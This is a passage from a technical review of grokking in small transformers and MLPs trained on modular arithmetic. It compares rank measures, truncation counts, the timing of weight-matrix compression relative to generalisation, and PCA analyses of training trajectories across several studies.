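Attention heads have more freedom. A head scores a pair of positions by the dot product of a query, $W_Q x$, and a key, $W_K y$. Rotating all the queries and keys together preserves every dot product. The rotation leaves the singular values of each matrix as they were, but it changes the individual weights, and with them any comparison of the matrix's coordinates between checkpoints or networks. As Zhao and colleagues set out, a head also allows stretching. Any invertible matrix *A* can act on the queries if its inverse transpose acts on the keys:

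$$W_Q \to A W_Q, \qquad W_K \to A^{-\top} W_K$$

Stretching does change the singular values. Take a small head in which both matrices are the 2 × 2 identity, and multiply the first coordinate of the queries by 10 and that of the keys by 0.1:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

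Each matrix now has one direction ten times as strong as the other, which looks like a drop in rank. But the product of the matrices is still the identity, so the head behaves exactly as before.

Other measures have the same problem. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down scales their gradients in opposite directions, which can change a ranking of heads by gradient size. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises a similar objection to comparing cosines or singular values within a head's own space.

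The remedy is to measure products as well as single matrices. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), two products fully determine what an attention head does. In the notation used here, they are $W_Q^\top W_K$, which sets where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$, which sets what it passes on. Similarly, $W_U W_{out}$ determines how the MLP activations contribute to the logits in the one-layer transformer. Single matrices are still worth recording because a product does not show which of its factors changed. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both change while $W_Q^\top W_K$ stays fixed, only the head's internal coordinates have changed.

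A ReLU layer has no such product, because the nonlinearity lies between $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$. Instead, a researcher can divide each unit's incoming weights by their length, multiply its outgoing weights by that same length, and then measure both matrices. This fixes the arbitrary scales without changing the function the layer computes.

### Measures of rank

Three common measures estimate how many large singular values a matrix has. Let the singular values be $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and let $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ be the share of $\sigma_i$ in their sum.

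$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

If *k* singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all three measures equal *k*. They differ in how much weight they give weak directions. Effective rank also has two versions. Mehendale and Chopra compute it from the shares above, while Truong uses shares of the squared singular values, $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$.

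Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares, depends on whether the shares are computed from the singular values or their squares. For example, singular values of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 sum to 14, so the first has a share of 0.714 and each of the others 0.071. The entropy of these shares is 0.994, which gives an effective rank of 2.7. The squares sum to 104, so the first share is 0.962 and each of the others is 0.0096, which gives an entropy of 0.216 and an effective rank of 1.2.

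| Singular values | Effective rank, values | Effective rank, squares | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1, 1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The two conventions can also give different sizes for the same change. If the second of two strong directions fades from 10 to 1, as in the last two rows, effective rank falls by 13% when computed from the values and by 43% when computed from their squares. Under a threshold such as "a fall of at least 30%", this would count as compression only if the values were squared. Squaring makes the measure more sensitive to the strongest directions and less sensitive to changes among the weak ones.

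Measurements from trained networks show a similar spread. In MLPs trained on modular addition without a fixed norm, Truong found that the embedding's rank at the onset was 2.5 to 2.6 times its value late in training by effective rank, 2.2 times by participation ratio and 1.4 to 1.7 times by stable rank. A study that compares matrices should therefore use the same measure and convention for all of them.

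A measure's name may not show what it was applied to. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that "spectral entropy" can refer to the singular values of a weight matrix or to the spectrum of the network's internal activity across inputs. The activity spectrum depends on the data as well as the weights, and several matrices contribute to it, so a change in its entropy cannot be attributed to any one matrix from this measure alone.

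### Counting the directions a network needs

Rank measures describe the weights but don't test whether the network uses them, so Mehendale and Chopra also counted singular directions by their effect, in two ways. Both counts start by reducing one matrix to its *k* strongest singular directions and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

- The **accuracy count** is the smallest *k* that keeps 99% of the test accuracy.
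- The **output count** is the smallest *k* that keeps the network's outputs within 10%.

If *f* stands for all the outputs on the test inputs, and $f_{[k]}$ for the outputs after the cut, the output count is the smallest *k* for which

$$\|f_{[k]} - f\| \le 0.1\,\|f\|$$

For networks trained with cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the differences between logits, they first subtracted each input's mean logit.

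The accuracy count is flawed because it can fall even when the weakest directions of a matrix contribute exactly as much as before. This happens because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose deleting those directions reduces the correct answer's lead over the next-largest output by 0.3. If the lead is 0.1, the deletion changes the prediction, so the count has to include those directions. Once training has raised the lead to 0.5, the same deletion leaves a lead of 0.2 and the prediction stays the same, so the count no longer has to include them.

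This lead is called the margin. When margins grow relative to the effect of the weak directions, the accuracy count falls even if the outputs still depend on the same directions. Margins often grow as a network generalises, so this fall can easily be mistaken for a sign of grokking. The output count avoids this problem by comparing the outputs themselves.

### One transformer that narrows and one MLP that does not

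Mehendale and Chopra applied both counts to two kinds of network trained on addition modulo 97. The first is a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues. They trained it with cross-entropy loss on 30% of the addition table for 25,000 steps, with a weight decay of 1. The network grokked with 29 of 30 random seeds. They used the remaining run and six runs with weaker decay as controls, because these memorised the training examples without generalising.

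The second is an MLP with 128 hidden units, each of which squares its input. It trained on 35% of the table for 100,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.01. Its loss was the squared error between its output and a target vector with a 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. All 15 seeds grokked, at around step 12,600. Five more MLPs trained on random labels.

In the transformer, the output counts of $W_E$, $W_{in}$, $W_{out}$ and $W_U$ fell from between 27 and 53 three thousand steps before the onset to between 11 and 17 at the onset, and to between 8 and 13 by the end of training. The final accuracy counts were almost the same, so large margins do not explain the small numbers. The output counts also fell in the controls, but finished two to nine times as high as in the runs that grokked. Mehendale and Chopra call the narrowing "subspace crystallization".

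In the MLP, only the accuracy count narrowed.

| MLP training step | Test accuracy | Median margin | Accuracy count of $W_1$ | Output count of $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
| 12,500 | 96% | 0.105 | 110 | – |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the accuracy count fell from 110 to 65, while the margin more than quadrupled. The output count stayed near 122 throughout, compared with 116 for an untrained network and 123 for the networks trained on random labels. The MLP therefore seems to discard about 40% of its directions as it generalises if we judge by accuracy, but none if we judge by its outputs.

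Mehendale and Chopra confirmed that the directions left out of the accuracy count still matter. They added random noise, 30% as large as the inputs, to the hidden units' inputs. Accuracy fell to 92% when the noise was confined to the directions included in the count, and to 71% when it was confined to the rest.

The later rise of the accuracy count, from 65 to 89, also has an explanation that does not involve the weak directions changing. Write a hidden unit's input as $h_s + h_w$, where the two parts come from the strong and the weak directions. Because the unit squares its input, deleting the weak part removes

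$$(h_s + h_w)^2 - h_s^2 = 2h_s h_w + h_w^2$$

Late in training, the strongest 65 directions grew by 50%, while the other 63 stayed nearly the same size. As the strong directions grew, the term $2h_s h_w$ about doubled, while the margin rose by only 30%. Deleting the weak directions then changed more predictions, and the accuracy count went up.

### Architecture or loss

Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference between the two networks mainly to architecture. About four frequencies hold 90% of the Fourier power in the transformer's embedding. Each frequency needs one direction for its cosine and one for its sine, so four should take up about eight directions, close to the accuracy counts of 7.7 to 8.8 for $W_E$, $W_{out}$ and $W_U$. Attention also writes into almost the same directions that $W_{in}$ reads, so the MLP block's input already lies in a few directions. The stand-alone MLP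 reads *a* and *b* separately, so each frequency takes up four directions of its first matrix. It also spreads its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies.

The loss matters too. A target vector with a single 1 has equal power in all 97 of its Fourier components. For a network that matches its targets, dropping one frequency removes two components and changes the outputs by

$$\sqrt{2/97} \approx 14\%$$

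This exceeds the 10% that the number of outputs allows, so squared error forces such a network to keep every frequency. Cross-entropy mainly requires the correct answer to score highest.

To separate the two explanations, Mehendale and Chopra also trained the MLP with cross-entropy. Its output count was still about 120 just after the onset, then fell slowly to between 70 and 81 by the end of training. Matching the transformer's weight decay per step made the MLP grok sooner but left its final output count at 118. Neither the loss nor the weight decay was enough to make an MLP narrow during the transition.

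This supports the explanation by architecture, but only for networks trained with cross-entropy. The comparison also needs a transformer trained with squared error. By the calculation above, that transformer would also need every frequency if it matched its targets, and its output matrix could not narrow to eight directions. A low output count may therefore require both a suitable architecture and a suitable loss. If so, grokking without a fall in the output count is not evidence of a different mechanism.

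### The value matrix and other attention weights

Not all of the transformer's matrices compressed. The table gives each matrix's accuracy count at the end of training and the number of directions that hold 99% of its squared norm.

| Matrix | Largest possible rank | Accuracy count, grokked | 99% of squared norm, grokked | 99% of squared norm, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 97 | 7.7 | 30.4 | 34–44 |
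| $W_Q$ | 32 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| $W_K$ | 32 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4–19 |
| $W_V$ | 32 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 30–31 |
| $W_O$ | 128 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 42–52 |
| $W_{in}$ | 128 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 68–84 |
| $W_{out}$ | 128 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 61–79 |
| $W_U$ | 98 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 62–73 |

The value matrix $W_V$ is the exception because it needs 24 of its 32 possible directions to hold 99% of its squared norm, not many fewer than the controls. This may be partly due to how Mehendale and Chopra combined the four heads. A maximum rank of 32 implies that they stacked the heads' matrices on one shared set of 32 coordinates. Each head can rotate its own coordinates freely if $W_O$ compensates, so the rank of the stack depends partly on how the heads line up. For example, four heads that each use the same six directions of the shared space would give a rank of 6, but could give 24 after independent rotations. The product $W_O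 W_V$ for each head does not depend on these rotations, so measuring it would show whether the value weights really are an exception.

The low rank of $W_Q$ results from the input format and weight decay, not from grokking. The answer is read only from the final position, which always holds the symbol "=", so each head has a single query vector and the gradients of its query and key matrices have rank one. Once weight decay has removed the random starting weights, only four directions remain, one per head. $W_Q$ also had rank 4 in every control, and $W_K$ kept 18 or 19 directions only where weight decay was too weak to have removed its starting values. Without controls, the fall of $W_Q$ to rank 4 would look like the clearest compression in the network.

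The measures can give quite different results for the same matrix. In the embedding, thirty directions account for 99% of the squared norm, but fewer than eight are enough to maintain the network's accuracy. Measured by squared norm, the grokked embeddings are only slightly more compressed than those of the controls.

### Truncating the weights or their change

One result seems to contradict the small counts in the transformer. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers on addition, multiplication and $x^2 + y^2$ modulo 97 at the same time, then cut their attention and MLP matrices to half of full rank. In the smallest model, average accuracy fell to 67% at a weight decay of 0.1 and to 3.5% at a decay of 1. Keeping 50 of the 128 directions preserved about 88% of the squared norm, but accuracy was still at chance. Xu concluded that the individual matrices are effectively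 full-rank, although three to five directions, each spanning all the matrices, were enough to recover most of the accuracy.

The two studies applied truncation differently. Mehendale and Chopra truncated one matrix at a time, whereas Xu truncated all of them together, so the errors could add up. Xu's networks also had three tasks to solve. Perhaps most importantly, Xu truncated the change in each matrix since the start of training, $W_{final} - W_{init}$, rather than the final matrix itself.

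At a weight decay of 1, the smallest model took about 25,000 steps to grok, and by then decay had removed almost all of its starting weights. The change $W_{final} - W_{init}$ therefore contains almost all of $W_{init}$ with its sign reversed, and $W_{init}$ is a random, full-rank matrix. Cutting the change to rank 64 removes part of this term, so some of the random starting weights stay in the reconstructed matrix as noise.

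The spectrum is consistent with this explanation. In the smaller models, it took 50–52% of the change's directions to capture 90% of its squared norm, and about 80% to capture 99%. For a large square matrix of independent random entries, the figures are about 51% and 77%. The comparison is rough because the MLP matrices are not square. Truncating the final weights of the same networks, one matrix at a time, would show how much of the apparent full rank comes from the subtraction.

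## Dating the change in each part of the network

A weight matrix changes over thousands of steps, so a researcher can date the change by its start, midpoint, steepest point or end. In two similar transformers, one pair of researchers dated the fall in rank to about 900 steps after the onset, and another researcher dated it to about 27,000 steps after. Both can be right, because the first date marks the steepest point and the second marks the end. We can compare the parts of a network only if we date them all by the same rule in the same runs.

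### A procedure for dating

1. Fix the test accuracy that counts as the onset, such as 90% or 95%, before looking at the weights.
2. Measure every matrix at the same checkpoints, starting after the random initial weights have faded. At a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, about 2% of them remain at step 4,000. In the transformers of *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, this fading alone lowered the effective rank of $W_{in}$ to about 60% of its starting value, independently of grokking.
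3. Train well past the onset, ideally for several times as long as the network took to reach it.
4. Take each matrix's final value from the last part of the run, and check that it has levelled off.
5. Record the midpoint of the fall and the settling time, which is the first step at which the measure comes within a stated tolerance of its final value.
6. Mark the runs that ended before a matrix settled. Dropping them would make the average settling time too early, because slow matrices are the most likely to be missing.

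Truong defines the settling time as the first step *t* after the onset *T* at which

$$r(t) - r_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\big[r(T) - r_\infty\big]$$

Here *r* is the effective rank, $r_\infty$ is its average over the last tenth of the run, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The lag is the settling time minus the onset.

This rule needs two changes before we can use it to compare matrices. It searches only after the onset, so the lag cannot be negative, and a matrix that settled before the onset would get the wrong date. The tolerance is also a share of the fall that remains at the onset, which makes the rule stricter for matrices that compress early. A matrix that has completed 87% of its fall by the onset must come within 1.3% of the total fall to count as settled, while one that has completed only 25% must come within 7.5%. Searching from a common early step and measuring the tolerance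 against the total fall would solve both problems.

### Rank at the onset and rank at the end

Truong developed the procedure to test the common shortcut of measuring a matrix's rank at the onset and treating it as a property of the finished solution. The main experiments used a two-layer MLP with a learned embedding, trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Truong held the total weight norm fixed during each run, at 1.00 to 1.40 times the norm that freely trained networks have when they grok, and ran each setting with six seeds for 200,000 steps.

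In every setting that generalised fully, the embedding's effective rank at the onset (90% test accuracy) was about three to five times its final value. At a relative norm of 1.05, for example, it fell from 48 at the onset to 12 at the end of training. At a relative norm of 1.00, where the network did not generalise fully, the rank was similar at the onset (46) but fell only to 42.

Truong leaves the 1.00 setting out of the timing analysis because its test accuracy levelled off near 99% and a matrix that barely compresses has no meaningful settling time. Including it could create a false pattern in how settling times vary with the norm. The exclusion makes sense for dating, but the setting still counts against claim 1, that every parameter subset shows the signature. These networks met the 90% threshold for grokking even though their embeddings did not compress.

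In the remaining settings, the lag depended on the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Median lag, addition | Median lag, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,750 steps | 25,500 steps |
| 10% | 18,000 steps | 17,000 steps |
| 20% | 11,500 steps | 10,500 steps |

The safest conclusion is that the embedding took at least 10,000 steps to settle after the network generalised. Moving the onset threshold from 90% to 95% changed this lag by no more than 750 steps. Truong presents the lag as a correction to Yunis and colleagues (2024), who reported that low rank appears at the same time as generalisation.

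The norm affected the two dates differently. Networks with a larger norm reached the onset later, with rank correlations of 0.85 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication. The correlations between norm and settling time were only 0.29 and 0.18. When Truong had tested fewer norms, the correlation with settling time for addition was 0.95, so a single process seemed to determine both dates. The correlation weakened with more norms partly because networks with a larger norm grokked later but had a lower rank by then, so their rank had less left to fall.

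Final values can also be misleading. In some MLPs trained with weak weight decay instead of a fixed norm, the embedding's rank was about 22 at the onset and then held steady. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. If training had stopped on the first plateau, the rank would have passed the check for levelling off. The check can detect a rank that is still falling, but it can't rule out a later fall.

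The overstatement was smaller in a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation (LayerNorm). The ranks of the embedding and unembedding at the onset were typically 1.3 to 1.5 times their final values, though the ratio for $W_{out}$ reached 3.6 at the smallest norm. The embedding's median lag was about 27,000 steps, or 0.63 of the time to onset. These networks grokked erratically. Only 16 of 21 runs with a fixed norm reached 90% test accuracy, and several settings had one usable seed.

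The higher ratio for $W_{out}$ suggests that it had more compression left at the onset than the embedding did. But the ratio also depends on how much each matrix compresses in total, and Truong reports lags only for the embedding.

### What LayerNorm changes

To find out what controls the lag, Truong measured the share of the embedding's total fall in rank that was complete by the onset:

$$\text{share} = \frac{r(0) - r(T)}{r(0) - r_\infty}$$

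The share was 0.66 in an MLP and 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm. Adding LayerNorm to that transformer, with no other change, lowered the share to 0.25. With LayerNorm, most of the compression came after the network had generalised, and the rank at the onset was about 3.2 times its final value, compared with 1.5 times without it.

The comparison isolates LayerNorm well, but Truong ran it with few seeds and stopped training at 60,000 steps. If the embedding was still compressing then, the true final rank is lower and the share is below 0.25, so the run understates the effect of LayerNorm. The small number of seeds is a more serious problem because it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

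One natural explanation is scale invariance. Normalisation removes the overall size of its input, so a network might answer correctly while its embedding is still high-rank and compress later as the weight norm changes. Before running a test, Truong wrote down two predictions for a transformer that normalises only the size of each embedding vector:

- The share of compression complete by the onset should be below 0.40.
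- After the onset, the correlation between weight norm and rank should be below −0.30.

The correlation was −0.56, as predicted, but the share was 0.90, about the same as without normalisation. Truong therefore rejected the explanation. This result rules out normalising the size of the embedding vectors as the cause of the delay. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, applies a learned gain and acts at several points in the network, and any of these could still be the cause.

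### The order of events in one transformer

Mehendale and Chopra measured several changes in the same 29 transformers, which had no LayerNorm and all grokked. They dated the fall in the effective rank of $W_{in}$ by averaging the curve over five checkpoints and finding its steepest downward slope after step 4,000. When they tested this method on artificial curves, it dated a gradual fall correctly and a sudden one 500 steps too early, so any error would make the measured lag too short.

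The steepest fall came 905 steps after the onset on average. The onset ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000 across seeds, and the timing of the fall tracked it with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.02. All 29 networks had fitted their training data by step 250, so memorisation cannot explain when the fall occurred. The result also held in the 15 seeds that Mehendale and Chopra trained after defining the measure, where the average lag was 850 steps.

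Comparing seeds at the same training step gives further evidence. At step 10,000, the 17 networks that had not yet reached their onset needed an average of 77 directions to hold 99% of the squared norm of $W_{in}$, while the 12 that had passed it needed an average of 43. The one network that never grokked at this weight decay needed 84. The number of directions therefore depends on whether the network has generalised, not just on how long it has trained.

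The table gives the average time of each event across the 29 networks, relative to the onset (95% test accuracy). Restricted loss falls as the Fourier circuit forms, and excluded loss rises as the network loses its memorised solution.

| Event | Steps from onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss is halfway down | −1,966 |
| Effective rank of $W_{in}$ starts its late fall | −1,888 |
| Excluded loss is halfway up | −1,026 |
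| Output count of $W_{out}$ is halfway down | −957 |
| Output count of $W_{in}$ is halfway down | −862 |
| Output count of $W_U$ is halfway down | −741 |
| Output count of $W_E$ is halfway down | +26 |
| Effective rank of $W_{in}$ falls most steeply | +905 |

The embedding $W_E$ narrows 770 to 980 steps later than the other three matrices, as measured by output count (the number of directions needed to preserve the network's outputs). With 29 seeds, the standard error of each average is less than 100 steps, so this delay is unlikely to be due to chance. The other three averages are within 216 steps of one another, less than the 250 steps between checkpoints, so their order is uncertain.

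The two dates for $W_{in}$ are almost 1,800 steps apart, which is more than the gap between any two matrices. If a researcher dated one matrix by its output count and another by its effective rank, the choice of measure alone could create a larger gap than any real difference between them.

### How far the two studies agree

The lag to the steepest fall can be 900 steps even when the settling time is much longer. Suppose a matrix has rank 30 at the onset, falls to 12 over the next 2,000 steps, and then drifts steadily down to 8 over another 24,000. The steepest fall comes within 2,000 steps of the onset. With a tolerance of 10% of the total drop, the matrix settles when its rank reaches 10.2, which takes 12,800 steps from the onset.

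The different onset thresholds explain little. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy rose from 82% to 97% in the 500 steps before the onset, so a threshold of 90% would have put the onset fewer than 500 steps earlier.

Different ways of computing rank are also unlikely to explain the gap. Truong's transformers had a higher rank at the onset than at the end whether or not the singular values were squared. Mehendale and Chopra do not square them, which gives weak directions more weight. If those directions fade last, not squaring would make the rank settle later, but Mehendale and Chopra report the earlier dates.

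The results are closer when expressed as shares of the total fall in the embedding's effective rank, counting from the start of training. By the onset, 78% of the fall was complete in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, compared with 87% in Truong's transformer without LayerNorm. These figures are fairly close for two studies that used different moduli, thresholds and training lengths. In transformers without LayerNorm, then, most of the embedding's compression comes before the onset, and a smaller part continues long afterwards. Mehendale and Chopra trained for only 25,000 steps, so the networks that grokked last had just 4,000 steps left for this slow compression.

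Whether most compression comes before or after grokking can also depend on where the measurement starts. About 32% of the total fall in the effective rank of $W_{in}$ came after the onset, but the figure is 63% if the count starts once the initial weights have faded.

The results for MLPs are harder to reconcile. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, the effective rank of the first matrix started to fall about 6,400 steps after the onset and was falling fastest about 9,700 steps after. Truong found the same order, but here the fall was only about 10%, and it depended on a small constant in the optimiser, AdamW. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size plus this constant, which was $10^{-8}$ in these runs. Late in training, almost all the gradients were smaller than the constant, so AdamW behaved like gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. The strongest directions then grew and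 the effective rank fell. When Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with a constant of $10^{-6}$, the effective rank rose slightly instead and test accuracy stayed at 100%, so the network doesn't need this late compression to keep generalising. Repeating the experiment in Truong's MLPs would show whether their much larger compression also depends on the optimiser.

### Measures that change before the onset

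Other measures change earlier than rank. In Xu's runs, the commutator defect starts to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Truong contrasts the late fall in rank with circuit synchronisation, which Sivasankar placed about 1,700 steps before grokking in an earlier version of the paper. In the revised version, Sivasankar no longer claims that synchronisation predicts grokking.

Synchronisation measures how many hidden units respond to the same frequency. Sivasankar averages each unit's activity over all inputs with the same answer, finds the strongest frequency in the resulting profile, and counts how many units share that frequency. The result depends on the order of the answers. For multiplication modulo 7, the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 lists successive powers of 3. In this order, called discrete-logarithm order, multiplying two answers adds their positions, just as in modular addition.

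Sivasankar measured when units synchronised in transformers trained on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. With the activations in discrete-logarithm order, the units synchronised on average 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps before the onset, respectively. With the same activations in ordinary numerical order, the units appeared to synchronise 1,300 to 2,300 steps after the onset. The networks were identical, so the ordering accounts for the whole difference.

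Part of the lead for discrete-logarithm order came from using one threshold for both orders. Untrained networks already scored higher in that order, so the score had less far to rise. Sivasankar repeated the comparison with thresholds that required the same rise from each untrained level, and discrete-logarithm order still reached its threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime. Weight matrices also start from different levels, so comparing them requires the same adjustment.

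The time of synchronisation is also a weak predictor of when a particular network will grok. Across nine tasks, the rank correlation between the two times was only 0.18. In eight of the nine, the gap between them varied more across seeds than the grokking time did.

An early signal can also be a product of the analysis. Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how closely weights follow single Fourier waves, and recorded an alarm when the measure rose well above its average over an initial baseline period. In the MLPs, the alarm went off almost as soon as the baseline ended. Extending the baseline from 2,500 to 10,000 steps cut the alarm's median lead over grokking from 10,000 steps to 2,500. The alarm also went off in every MLP trained on random labels and, for the transformer's embedding, in all seven runs that never grokked.

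An alarm's lead time means little without its false-alarm rate. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report both in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They track the probabilities that a transformer gives to the correct answers on 100 fixed examples, and raise an alarm when a simple linear model can no longer describe how these probabilities change. In new runs, the alarm detected four of the five networks that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of the 12 that did not grok. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms. A signal like this uses only the network's outputs, so it can point to a period worth examining but does not date a change in any particular matrix.

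### The speeds of representation and readout

Chou and colleagues call the last layer of a network the readout and everything before it the encoder. The encoder produces a representation of the input, which the readout turns into scores. To track the encoder, they measure its critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which they can randomly project the representations and still separate the answers with a linear boundary at least half the time. A lower number means that the answers are easier to separate.

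They studied MLPs and transformers on modular addition, the composition of permutations and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on three of 40 input bits. The critical dimension fell gradually in every case. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already completed between 20% and 80% of its total fall on the training inputs and between 5% and 50% on the test inputs. If the encoder had started to learn only then, these shares would have been near zero. Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found a similar pattern in image classification. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example affects the output for another, had moved well away from its initial state before grokking.

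For the readout, Chou and colleagues measured how well the representation's geometry would guide the last layer towards the correct labels. Before the onset, this guidance was much better for training examples than for test examples. The gap was largest after the network fitted its training data and before the onset, and was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

The gap supports Chou and colleagues' conclusion that the readout learns faster than the encoder, but it does not show when the readout matrix changes, because they calculate the measure from the representation and the labels without using the readout's weights. The encoder also combines many matrices, which may change at different times. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the output counts of two encoder matrices, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$, fell at about the same time as the output count of the readout matrix $W_U$.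 Only the embedding changed clearly later. The boundary between early and late changes in those networks therefore lies inside the encoder.

A similar fall in critical dimension can also arise in different ways. The representations for each answer form a cluster. In MLPs, the centres of these clusters became more aligned, while the directions in which the clusters spread became less aligned. Transformers showed the reverse. So even if the fall happened at the same point in training in both architectures, that would not show that they reorganise their representations by the same process.

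### Whether the parts change at the same time

The best direct evidence on claim 2, that all parameter subsets change at the same time, comes from 29 transformers in which Mehendale and Chopra dated the change in four matrices, using the same measure in the same runs. On average, the embedding's output count falls 770 to 980 steps after those of the other three matrices. The claim therefore fails if "at the same time" means within 250 steps. The averages satisfy a limit of 1,000 steps, but individual runs may not. To check, a researcher would need to calculate the gaps within each run and report how many exceed the limit.

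In these networks, the transition in test accuracy from 16% to 97% took about 3,000 steps. The largest average gap between matrices is about a third as long. The four matrices all narrow during or close to this transition, but not all at the same time.

The order in which the matrices narrow is less certain because it depends on the measure. The embedding is the last of the four to narrow by output count, but the furthest ahead at the onset by effective rank. At that point, 22% of the fall in its effective rank remains, compared with 31% for $W_{in}$, 37% for $W_U$ and 38% for $W_{out}$. These percentages include the fading of the random initial weights, which may affect the matrices differently, but they still don't support the idea that the embedding always compresses last.

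Published dates for the embedding alone vary even more. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, regular patterns of similarity between the embedding vectors began to appear when training accuracy peaked, before test accuracy rose. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, loops in the embedding became more prominent at about the time of grokking, and Truong notes that this change came about 1,000 steps after the rise in test accuracy. In Truong's MLPs, the embedding's effective rank settled about 18,000 steps after the onset. These networks differ, so the dates are not directly comparable, but their variation is still a reason to state claim 2 for one measure and one point on its curve, such as the midpoint of the output count.

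No comparable evidence exists for settling times. Truong measured the lag only for the embedding, and most of Mehendale and Chopra's runs were too short to follow a long decline in every matrix. The other matrices in Truong's networks could have settled with the embedding or thousands of steps before or after it. Adding LayerNorm also moved most of the embedding's compression from before the onset to after it. If LayerNorm delays the other matrices by a different amount, it would change the gaps between their settling times and the embedding's.

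## Analysing training paths in low-dimensional subspaces

A coordinated change across many weight matrices can be too small to notice in any one of them. Researchers therefore also study training as a single path through weight space and look for the few directions that account for most of the movement. These directions span the trajectory subspace, which Xu calls the "execution manifold". Xu argues that a network stays confined to this subspace during the plateau, while the loss becomes steeply curved in other directions, and that the network generalises when it escapes the subspace.

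### From saved weights to a trajectory subspace

Xu applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each attention matrix. PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

1. Save the matrix every 100 training steps, which gives the snapshots $W_1, \dots, W_T$.
2. Subtract the starting matrix $W_0$ from each snapshot and write the result as a row of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers.
3. Stack the rows into one table and subtract the mean of each column.
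4. Compute the table's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and their directions, the principal components. Component *k* holds a share $\sigma_k^2/\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ of the variance.
5. Keep the first two or three components of every matrix. With four attention matrices in each of two layers, this gives a subspace of 16 or 24 dimensions.

The transformers had about 290,000 weights and were trained on six tasks modulo 97, with three seeds per task. They grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and $a^2+b^2$, but never generalised on $a^2+ab+b^2$ or $a^3+ab$. In the runs that grokked, the first component's share was 68–83%, which led Xu to call the weights' evolution "essentially one-dimensional".

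### What a random walk looks like under PCA

A path with no preferred direction can also look almost one-dimensional. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk in which every step is random and independent of the others. With many steps and far more dimensions than steps, component *k* holds a share of

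$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. This happens because each position is the sum of all earlier steps. Neighbouring snapshots share most of their history, so the slow change from the start of the walk to its end outweighs the quicker changes. The position along the first component follows half a period of a cosine, so the path also looks smooth. The share is still 61% for a walk of only 30 snapshots, about the number in Xu's addition runs.

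The formula does not depend on which coordinates we analyse, which matters when comparing parts of a network. In a random walk through all the weights, the query matrix, an MLP matrix and a random sample of several thousand coordinates would each have 61% of their variance in the first component and follow the same half-cosine over the same steps. They would match in this way even though the coordinates move independently.

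The observed 68–83% is above 61%, so the networks did not move purely at random, but a small steady drift is enough to account for the difference. Suppose the movement between two snapshots is a random step of length *s* plus a constant drift of length *v*. Over *n* snapshots, the drift contributes $nv^2/2s^2$ times as much variance as the random steps. With 30 snapshots, drifts of 12% to 31% of the random step's length reproduce the observed range. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the path of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, resembled a random walk with a large drift.

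Weight decay produces a drift of this kind. It shrinks the starting weights, which moves each matrix in a straight line from $W_0$ towards zero. At the settings Xu used, less than 6% of $W_0$ remains by step 2,900, when the addition runs grokked. This movement is the same whatever the network learns. Subtracting $0.999^t\,W_0$, instead of $W_0$, from the snapshot at step *t* would remove this movement from the analysis.

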